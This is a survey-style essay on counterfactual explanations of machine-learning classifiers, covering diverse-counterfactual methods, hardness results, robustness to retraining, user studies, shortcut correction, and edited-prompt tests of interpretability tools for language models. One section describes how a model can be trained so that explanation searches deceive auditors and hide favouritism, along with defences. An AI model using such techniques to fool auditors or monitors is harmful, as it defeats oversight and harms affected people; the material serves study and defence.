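### Returning several answers

Wachter and colleagues already thought that a varied set of counterfactuals might often help more than the closest one. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced, searches for k of them together. It minimises

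(1/k) Σ loss(f(c_i), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(c_i, x) − λ₂ det(K),  with K_ij = 1/(1 + d(c_i, c_j))

The first two terms push each counterfactual c_i toward the desired class y and keep it near the original x. The determinant, det(K), rewards variety. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they separate. By L1 distance, (1.8, 1.4) and (2, 1) are 0.6 apart and score 0.61, while (2, 1) and (1, 3) are 3 apart and score 0.94. The determinant grows slowly once D is large, so moving the counterfactuals even further apart adds little.

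Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets, generating up to ten counterfactuals for each of 500 people. Nearly all were valid and distinct. Restarting an ordinary search from random points did much worse on data about bail decisions, where most of the ten counterfactuals were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's greater variety came with a trade-off, as its counterfactuals were further from the original inputs.

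A set of counterfactuals can show how features trade off. From (2, 1) alone, the loan applicant can't tell how much a year in the job counts. With (1, 3) as well, she can work out that one unit of income counts as much as two years, as long as the decision boundary between the two points is straight. To measure this kind of information, Mothilal and colleagues gave a simple program the original record and at most ten counterfactuals, and it gave each new case the label of the nearest one. Near the original, it imitated the classifier about as accurately as LIME, which used 5,000 samples. The program stands in for a person who reasons perfectly from examples, so the test measures the information in the set rather than what people learn from it.

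A set of counterfactuals can also reveal a factor that a single one would leave out. One defendant would have got bail if the charge had been a misdemeanour instead of a felony, or if the defendant had been white. A court that gave only the nearest counterfactual might have mentioned only the charge. But someone still has to choose which counterfactuals to include, and even ten varied ones can all leave out race.

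### Nine axioms and five kinds of explanation

Amgoud and Cooper list nine properties that one might want from a method and distinguish weak from strong validity. They assume that each feature has finitely many values.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | There is always at least one explanation |
| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Inputs in the same class get the same explanations |
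| Feasibility | Explanations contain only values that the input has |
| Coreness | Explanations contain only values shared by every input in the class |
| Sceptical validity | Changing all the listed values, in any way, changes the class |
| Novelty | Explanations contain only values that the input lacks |
| Strong validity | No input with the listed values is in the original class |
| Weak validity | Putting the listed values into this input changes its class |

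They prove that success can't hold together with any of these combinations:

- non-triviality and coreness
- feasibility and sceptical validity
- feasibility and weak validity
- novelty and strong validity
- non-triviality, feasibility and novelty
- non-triviality, equivalence and feasibility
- non-triviality, equivalence and novelty

Some of these clashes are almost a matter of definition. Putting an input's own values back into it changes nothing, for example, so feasibility rules out weak validity. Others arise because for some classifiers no suitable explanation exists. Amgoud and Cooper imagine a classifier for choosing where to take a friend. It outputs "beach" on hot days, "mountain" if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing, and "cinema" otherwise. The two mountain cases share no values, so no single explanation can consist of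 values found in both.

The combinations that remain produce five kinds of explanation.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | No day is a beach day unless it is hot |
| Local necessary reason | On a mild day with a climber, any other temperature would change "mountain" |
| Global sufficient reason | A friend who likes reading never goes to the mountain |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | For the climber on a mild day, "reading" is a new value that always rules out "mountain" |
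| Credulous sufficient reason | On a freezing day with a reader, "skiing" would change "cinema" to "mountain" |

The last kind always exists if every feature may change, but it offers only weak validity, as nearly all existing methods do. For example, a skier on a mild day still goes to the cinema. Amgoud and Cooper suggest that people would prefer necessary reasons, which are short and cover many changes at once, but they didn't test this on people.

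Necessary reasons also work badly as explanations of loan decisions. An income of £20,000 isn't a necessary reason for a refusal, because the bank would also refuse the applicant on £10,000. The same problem arises with most numerical features that steadily raise a score as they increase.

### Why a method can seldom promise the closest counterfactual

Checking that a counterfactual is valid takes one run of the classifier, but proving it is the closest requires showing that every closer input fails to change the prediction. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collected the known results on how hard this is.

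| Model | Finding the closest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, such as the bank's | Easy |
| Decision tree | Easy |
| Monotonic classifier | Easy |
| Network with ReLU units (a standard type) | Hard |
| Ensemble of trees, networks or linear classifiers | Hard |
| k-nearest neighbours | Hard for yes-or-no features or L1 distance, easy for continuous features with L2 |

"Easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and "hard" means NP-hard. Extra requirements can make an easy case hard. If the counterfactual must also be plausible, and plausibility is measured with a neural network, finding one is hard even for a linear classifier.

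Finding even an approximately optimal counterfactual is hard in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues study the objective of Wachter and colleagues, which is the sum of the gap in the score and a penalty for changing the input. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of 2^p(n) of the minimum, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, averages of decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, all with binary inputs. The proofs encode a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, in the model, so that even a very loose approximation would solve the puzzle.

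Such models may be rare in practice, and the case of continuous features is mostly open. A valid counterfactual is also often easy to find, since any training example that the classifier puts in the target class is one, though it may be far from the input. Artelt and colleagues therefore advise aiming for reasonable counterfactuals instead of optimal ones. For a neural network, "the closest counterfactual" usually means the closest one that a particular search found.

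### Three demands for stability

A "robust" counterfactual can mean three different things.

*Stability to input changes* means that nearly identical people get nearly identical explanations. Even a search that always finds the closest change can lack this stability. Suppose a different bank lends to anyone with an income of 2 or two years in the job. For an applicant with an income of 1.1 and one year in the job, the closest change is to earn more. For an applicant with an income of 1 and 1.1 years in the job, it is to wait. Both explanations are correct, and the difference between them comes from the bank's rule. Hase and Shen's objection to smoothing over small perturbations applies here, because forcing the two explanations to match would misdescribe the classifier.

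*Stability to model changes* means a counterfactual still works after the bank updates its classifier. *Agreement between methods* means different algorithms give the same explanation of the same decision.

The original example of a bank with a linear model shows that a counterfactual can be stable in one way but not in another. The nearest counterfactual by L2 distance moves smoothly as the applicant's features change, but a small rise in the threshold makes it fail, and a method that uses L1 distance gives a different answer. This disagreement alone doesn't show that either method is faulty, because they measure different things. Brughmans and colleagues add that disagreement can be useful when everyone wants the same outcome, as a doctor and patient usually do, since more explanations mean more options. It is a problem when the bank and the applicant have opposing interests and the bank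 chooses the explanation.

### After the bank retrains its model

Suppose the bank raises its threshold from 5 to 5.2 while the applicant is working towards (1.8, 1.4). When she gets there, her score is now −0.2, so the bank refuses her again. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that counterfactuals close to a decision boundary are especially fragile when a model changes.

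The obvious remedy is to require a margin above the threshold. If the search had required a score of 0.2 under the old rule, it would have returned (1.88, 1.44), at a distance of 0.984 instead of 0.894. The applicant would have needed another £1,600 of income and about two more weeks in the job. But this margin protects only against a change in the threshold. If the threshold stays at 5 and the weight on income falls from 2 to 1.8, she scores −0.18 at (1.88, 1.44) and the bank refuses her.

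*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user set the margin by choosing the minimum average probability that a group of models must give to the target class. Raising this minimum moves the counterfactual further from the original, to where more of the models agree.

Developers of robust methods have usually tested them against the changes they had in mind. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones against the same set of changes. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets and generated counterfactuals for people with unfavourable predictions. They made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, and checked whether the counterfactuals still received a favourable prediction. The changes included retraining from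 a new random start, adding or deleting data, choosing a different architecture and slightly shifting the network's weights.

The table covers two of the datasets, one on breast cancer and one on credit (HELOC). Each percentage is the share of initially valid counterfactuals that stayed valid, averaged over all eight kinds of change.

| Method | What it guards against | Survived, cancer | Survived, credit | Distance, credit |
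|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | Nothing | 67.8% | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest training example | Nothing | 94.8% | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| RBR | Shifts in the data near the boundary | 77.1% | 66.8% | 0.487 |
| ROAR-LIME | Changes to a linear approximation | 94.9% | 92.7% | 0.477 |
| APΔS | Random small shifts in the weights | 58.5% | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | Differences among 32 retrained networks | 97.0% | 97.8% | 0.920 |
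| RNCE | Every small shift in the weights | 98.5% | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced | Low or uneven scores around the altered input | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.959 |

Nearly half of the ordinary search's counterfactuals failed on the credit data. The ranking of methods also depended on the kind of change. On the cancer data, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals survived small shifts in the weights, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. This is consistent with its guarantee, which covers only small shifts, the mildest change in the test. Those shifts altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.92% for retraining on a random resample of the data.

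APΔS did far better on the credit data, perhaps because it uses sample updates to estimate how large a shift to allow for, and that estimate was about six times larger there. It also gave the closest counterfactuals on every dataset, so robustness doesn't always require a greater distance. RobX was the most reliable method throughout, but its stricter setting raised the distance on the credit data from 0.959 to 1.367 with no visible gain in survival.

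A method can have a high survival rate even if many of its counterfactuals are invalid from the start, because the rate covers only the valid ones. On a wine quality dataset, 93.1% of ROAR-LIME's valid counterfactuals survived, but only 72.8% of its counterfactuals had been valid for the original network. So 67.8% of all its counterfactuals were valid at first and stayed valid. Kostrzewa and Zięba used only numerical features and two classes, and they didn't consider how long people would need to make the suggested changes.

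### Models trained to mislead the search

A bank can also train a model so that a correctly run search for counterfactuals gives misleading results. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) does this by exploiting gradient searches' tendency to get stuck in local optima. The paper trains a network so that searches from unaltered records end far away for everyone, but a small, fixed change to a record leads the same search to a much closer counterfactual. An auditor who compared two groups would find that both needed equally large changes. The bank could then quietly apply the small change to the records of a favoured group and offer its members easier terms. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year was enough to produce the closer counterfactual.

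They tried this against four search methods, including DiCE and the prototype method, on the German credit data and on data about violent crime in US communities. In the clearest case, the average distance to a low-risk prediction was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others. After the small change, the distance for the others fell to 1.8. Across all the tests, the hidden counterfactuals were 1.8 to 20.1 times closer, and the networks' accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. The effect was much weaker on the credit data, which had 7 usable features instead of 99.

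This is a failure of stability to input changes, so one check is to start the search from a randomly shifted copy of the record. On the crime data, that cut the hidden advantage from 20.1 times to 1.2 times, and the manipulated network's accuracy was only 75.3%. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller network also helped, although a network with a quarter of the parameters was about 8 percentage points less accurate. An auditor might also keep the search method secret, since the manipulation depends on the owner knowing it. Slack and colleagues left open whether a model built to fool one search would fool another.

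They also call for search methods that are guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual instead of stopping at a local optimum. Such guarantees are practical for a linear classifier like the bank's, but the hardness results suggest they are impractical for large neural networks.

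## Whether counterfactuals help people understand or correct a model

User studies of explanations measure four outcomes: whether people are satisfied with an explanation, trust the model after reading it, can predict the model's answers to new inputs, and can find or fix a fault in the model. An explanation can succeed on some and fail on others.

Suppose the bank's classifier also uses sex, but the counterfactual the applicant receives changes only her income. She may find it clear, trust the bank more and correctly predict that a pay rise would get her the loan. But she can't predict what the bank would decide for a man with her income, and an auditor would learn nothing about the discrimination from it. Keane and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a model more when its explanations avoided features such as gender and race. A counterfactual that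 changed her sex would expose the discrimination but would probably lower her trust.

### A survey of 100 methods

Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and reported that researchers had tested only 21% of them on users, though elsewhere the paper gives the figure as 25 of the 100. Only seven papers compared one method with another, including the one that introduced fault-lines. Many of the other studies compared giving users a counterfactual with giving them no explanation. Such a comparison can show that some information is better than none, but not whether a prototype or an entropy ceiling improves the explanation.

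The survey dates from 2021, when the share of papers with user studies was falling because new methods were appearing so quickly. It also found little support for the common assumption that the sparsest explanation is best. The studies that showed a general benefit all used counterfactuals with a single change, but when Förster and colleagues varied the number, people rated explanations with two or three changes well above those with one.

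### What people like

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* recruited 167 people online to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method generated all of them, and it found a valid counterfactual for fewer than half of the test cases. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

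The answers to the five questions were mostly correlated, and a single underlying score accounted for 74% of their variation. People seem to have formed one general impression of each explanation, so a high rating for plausibility adds little information to a high rating for satisfaction.

The study then compared the combined ratings with seven standard computed measures, including sparsity and distance. Only one had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings across all the data. It compares how close the altered input is to its new class and to the nearest other class, and its correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. Another measure, of how little the changed features overlap, is close to what GRACE controls. Its overall correlation with the ratings was below 0.1 in magnitude, so the study provides no evidence that people generally prefer less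 redundant explanations.

On the mushroom data, the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several of the ratings, which the researchers interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But participants answered on a scale where 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no". Unless the researchers reversed the scale before computing the correlations, which they don't mention, the negative correlations mean that participants preferred more and larger changes. Most of the correlations for the obesity data had the opposite sign from those for mushrooms, so neither interpretation supports a universal rule about sparsity. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

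Ratings also can't show whether an explanation accurately describes the model. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people ranked causal explanations, counterfactual explanations and no explanation for events in a smart home. The researchers reminded them before each scene that the explanations were correct, which is reasonable for a study of preferences but gave participants no reason to look for errors.

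### Predicting the model's next answer

Asking people to predict a model's output is a harder test, but it is easy to design badly. In the GRACE study, participants could mostly copy the change named in the explanation. In the bird and fault-line studies, participants may have learned about the animals instead of the classifier.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. They never asked people to predict an output that an explanation had already revealed, and they balanced the examples between the model's right and wrong answers so that people could not predict its output just by knowing the true answer. They also measured how well people predicted the model before seeing any explanations.

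Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people's incomes as above or below $50,000. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and made a second round of predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted its output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

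The counterfactual method showed a path of edits from the input to a nearby input in the other class, with the model's score at each step. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two columns and the last two group the same answers in different ways.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual path | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
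| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (if-then rules) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype network | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The prototype network is unrelated to Van Looveren and Klaise's method. It is a separate classifier that compares inputs with learned examples, so it can't explain an existing model.

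The counterfactual path had no significant effect anywhere, but the study was too small to rule one out. Each combination of method and dataset had about four participants, and the 95% interval for the counterfactual test runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 14. Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them in the counterfactual test. The combined explanation was among the highest rated but brought no clear improvement.

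A much larger study suggests that counterfactuals might still be worth giving to people, because participants were worse at reversing a model's output than at predicting it. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people used feature weights, decision rules or both to understand a small neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Over 27,600 trials, they either predicted the network's output or tried to reverse it by changing one attribute. Weights helped most with the wines, and rules helped most with the mushrooms.

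A counterfactual explanation supplies the change that these participants had trouble finding. But none of them were shown a counterfactual, and a person who is shown one might still be unable to work out another on their own.

Deliberately faulty explanations would be a useful control in such studies. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses this design with heat maps that overlap the decisive part of the input by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and measures how well people predict the classifier's output. A study of counterfactuals could include some that don't change the class. If people predicted the model equally well with those, any benefit would not come from the counterfactuals being valid.

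### Finding and correcting shortcuts

A classifier relies on a shortcut when it uses a cue that only happens to go with the right answer in its training data. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of correcting image classifiers that had learned shortcuts.

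In one dataset, nearly all the smiling faces had a bold watermark and nearly all the other faces had a faint one. The classifier correctly labeled 94% of validation images with the same bias, but only 51% of test images in which the watermark was unrelated to smiling. Most of the datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, with eight training images in each group that broke the pattern.

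The method based on counterfactuals, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), works as follows.

1. A diffusion-based program edits each image until the classifier changes its answer. Delzer and Bender made four such edits per image.
2. A teacher decides whether each edited image really belongs to the new class. If the edit turned a straight mouth into a smile, it does. If it only darkened the watermark, it doesn't.
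3. The program adds the images that the teacher rejected to the training data, with their original label. The classifier then sees more unsmiling faces with bold watermarks.
4. It retrains the classifier's last layer on the enlarged set.

Two of the four alternatives use no explanations. DFR retrains the last layer on a small balanced sample, and Group DRO gives more weight to groups on which the classifier does badly. The other two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, find the direction that represents the shortcut in the network's features. P-ClArC then removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises its use. All four need labels that identify which images contain the shortcut, and in this comparison those labels were correct.

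The table shows test accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. In the "one-sided" versions, only one class was strongly linked to the shortcut.

| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | Best alternative | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness; background | 51.1% | 79.6% | **94.5%** |
| The same, one-sided | 68.1% | **92.4%** | 91.5% |
| Smile; watermark | 51.3% | 68.7% | **79.6%** |
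| The same, one-sided | 59.4% | 80.5% | **86.6%** |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 74.5% | **79.1%** |
| The same, one-sided | 76.2% | 78.6% | **87.2%** |
| Tumour; hospital's colour cast | 55.3% | **81.3%** | 78.7% |
| The same, one-sided | 75.4% | **81.8%** | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicle's stage; its size | 72.5% | 82.7% | **83.9%** |

CFKD beat every alternative on six of the nine versions. It averaged 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC and 64.7% without correction. It is the only one of the five that can work when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, because it creates its own.

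It failed on the one-sided tumour data, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited tissue images but couldn't tell what had gone wrong, because they lacked the expertise to judge what a correct edit should look like.

The teacher was a second classifier, trained on balanced data without the shortcut, that stood in for a human expert. It had to judge 4,000 edits for 1,000 images, and a tired or uncertain pathologist might do much worse. The comparison is also less independent than the title suggests, since Bender helped to create CFKD. DFR was also at a disadvantage because it had to retrain on images that the classifier had often already memorised.

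The results are therefore good evidence that counterfactuals can help repair a classifier when a reliable judge is available. The study gives no detection rate for counterfactuals, so it does not show how often people notice a shortcut. The edited faces show that detection is possible, since a counterfactual that changes only the watermark points directly to the problem. Abid and colleagues' tests with planted causes come closer to measuring a detection rate.

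The study tested another way of finding shortcuts, SpRAy, which groups similar heat maps so that a person can look for suspicious patterns. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, often after a lot of manual work. On the hair data, it grouped pictures by background colour instead of gender. Background colour may have been a second, unplanned shortcut, but there were no labels to check this.

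### Edited prompts as a test of explanations

For a language model, a counterfactual can simply be an edited prompt, and anyone who can run the model can see what the edit does. Researchers use such edits to test explanations, much as Hase and Bansal did. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the test in two phases. Let x be the original input, y the model's answer, x′ an altered input and e an explanation of y. A predictor P guesses the model's answer to x′ without the explanation and then with it:

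first guess = P(x, y, x′),  second guess = P(x, y, e, x′)

If the second guesses are more accurate than the first, the explanation was useful. The predictor can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that produces these tests automatically. CHIVE runs a language model many times on each prompt, and a second model looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. Most of the prompts come from real conversations. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. For example, Google's model Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters a and b.

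Each test question asks whether a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points or at most 15. They also removed edits that changed several things at once, edits whose effects they couldn't reproduce, and behaviours without a concrete cause. That left 1,294 questions about Gemma.

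The predictors were language models. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools for reading Gemma's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The first tool answers questions about the activations, the second describes them in words, and the third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks them into labelled features. Each score is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

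| Predictor | Transcript only | Answers questions | Describes in words | Labelled features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The tool that describes activations in words gave the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

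Its output could also mislead. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The description of the activations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

These results show the value of edited prompts as a test. The tools' output was often relevant, and someone rating it might well have found it convincing, but it did not improve predictions over those made from the transcript alone. The same tools had helped in earlier experiments on models trained to have a hidden quirk. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can provide evidence about internal states that no prompt edit isolates, but they advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

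The edits also work as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict which edits would change its own behaviour, then tested it on a new task in which users stated their opinion before asking for a moral judgement. Before training, it always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where removing the opinion did change the verdict and 9% of those where it didn't. But a different model trained on the same kind of data predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so there is no evidence that Qwen had learned to inspect its own workings. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to produce training data from a newer Qwen model.

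CHIVE provides little evidence about counterfactual explanations of images and tables, because it uses counterfactuals as test questions, not as the explanations being tested. No predictor received a prototype-guided digit or a list of changes to a loan application as an explanation. CHIVE's edits are also easier to trust than many edited photographs, because a program can rename two parameters without changing any other character.

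The test would be easy to apply to tabular data. A predictor could read one counterfactual for a refused applicant, guess how the bank would treat a different change to her record, and check the guess by running the classifier. Hase and Bansal's income test was similar but had only about four people per method.
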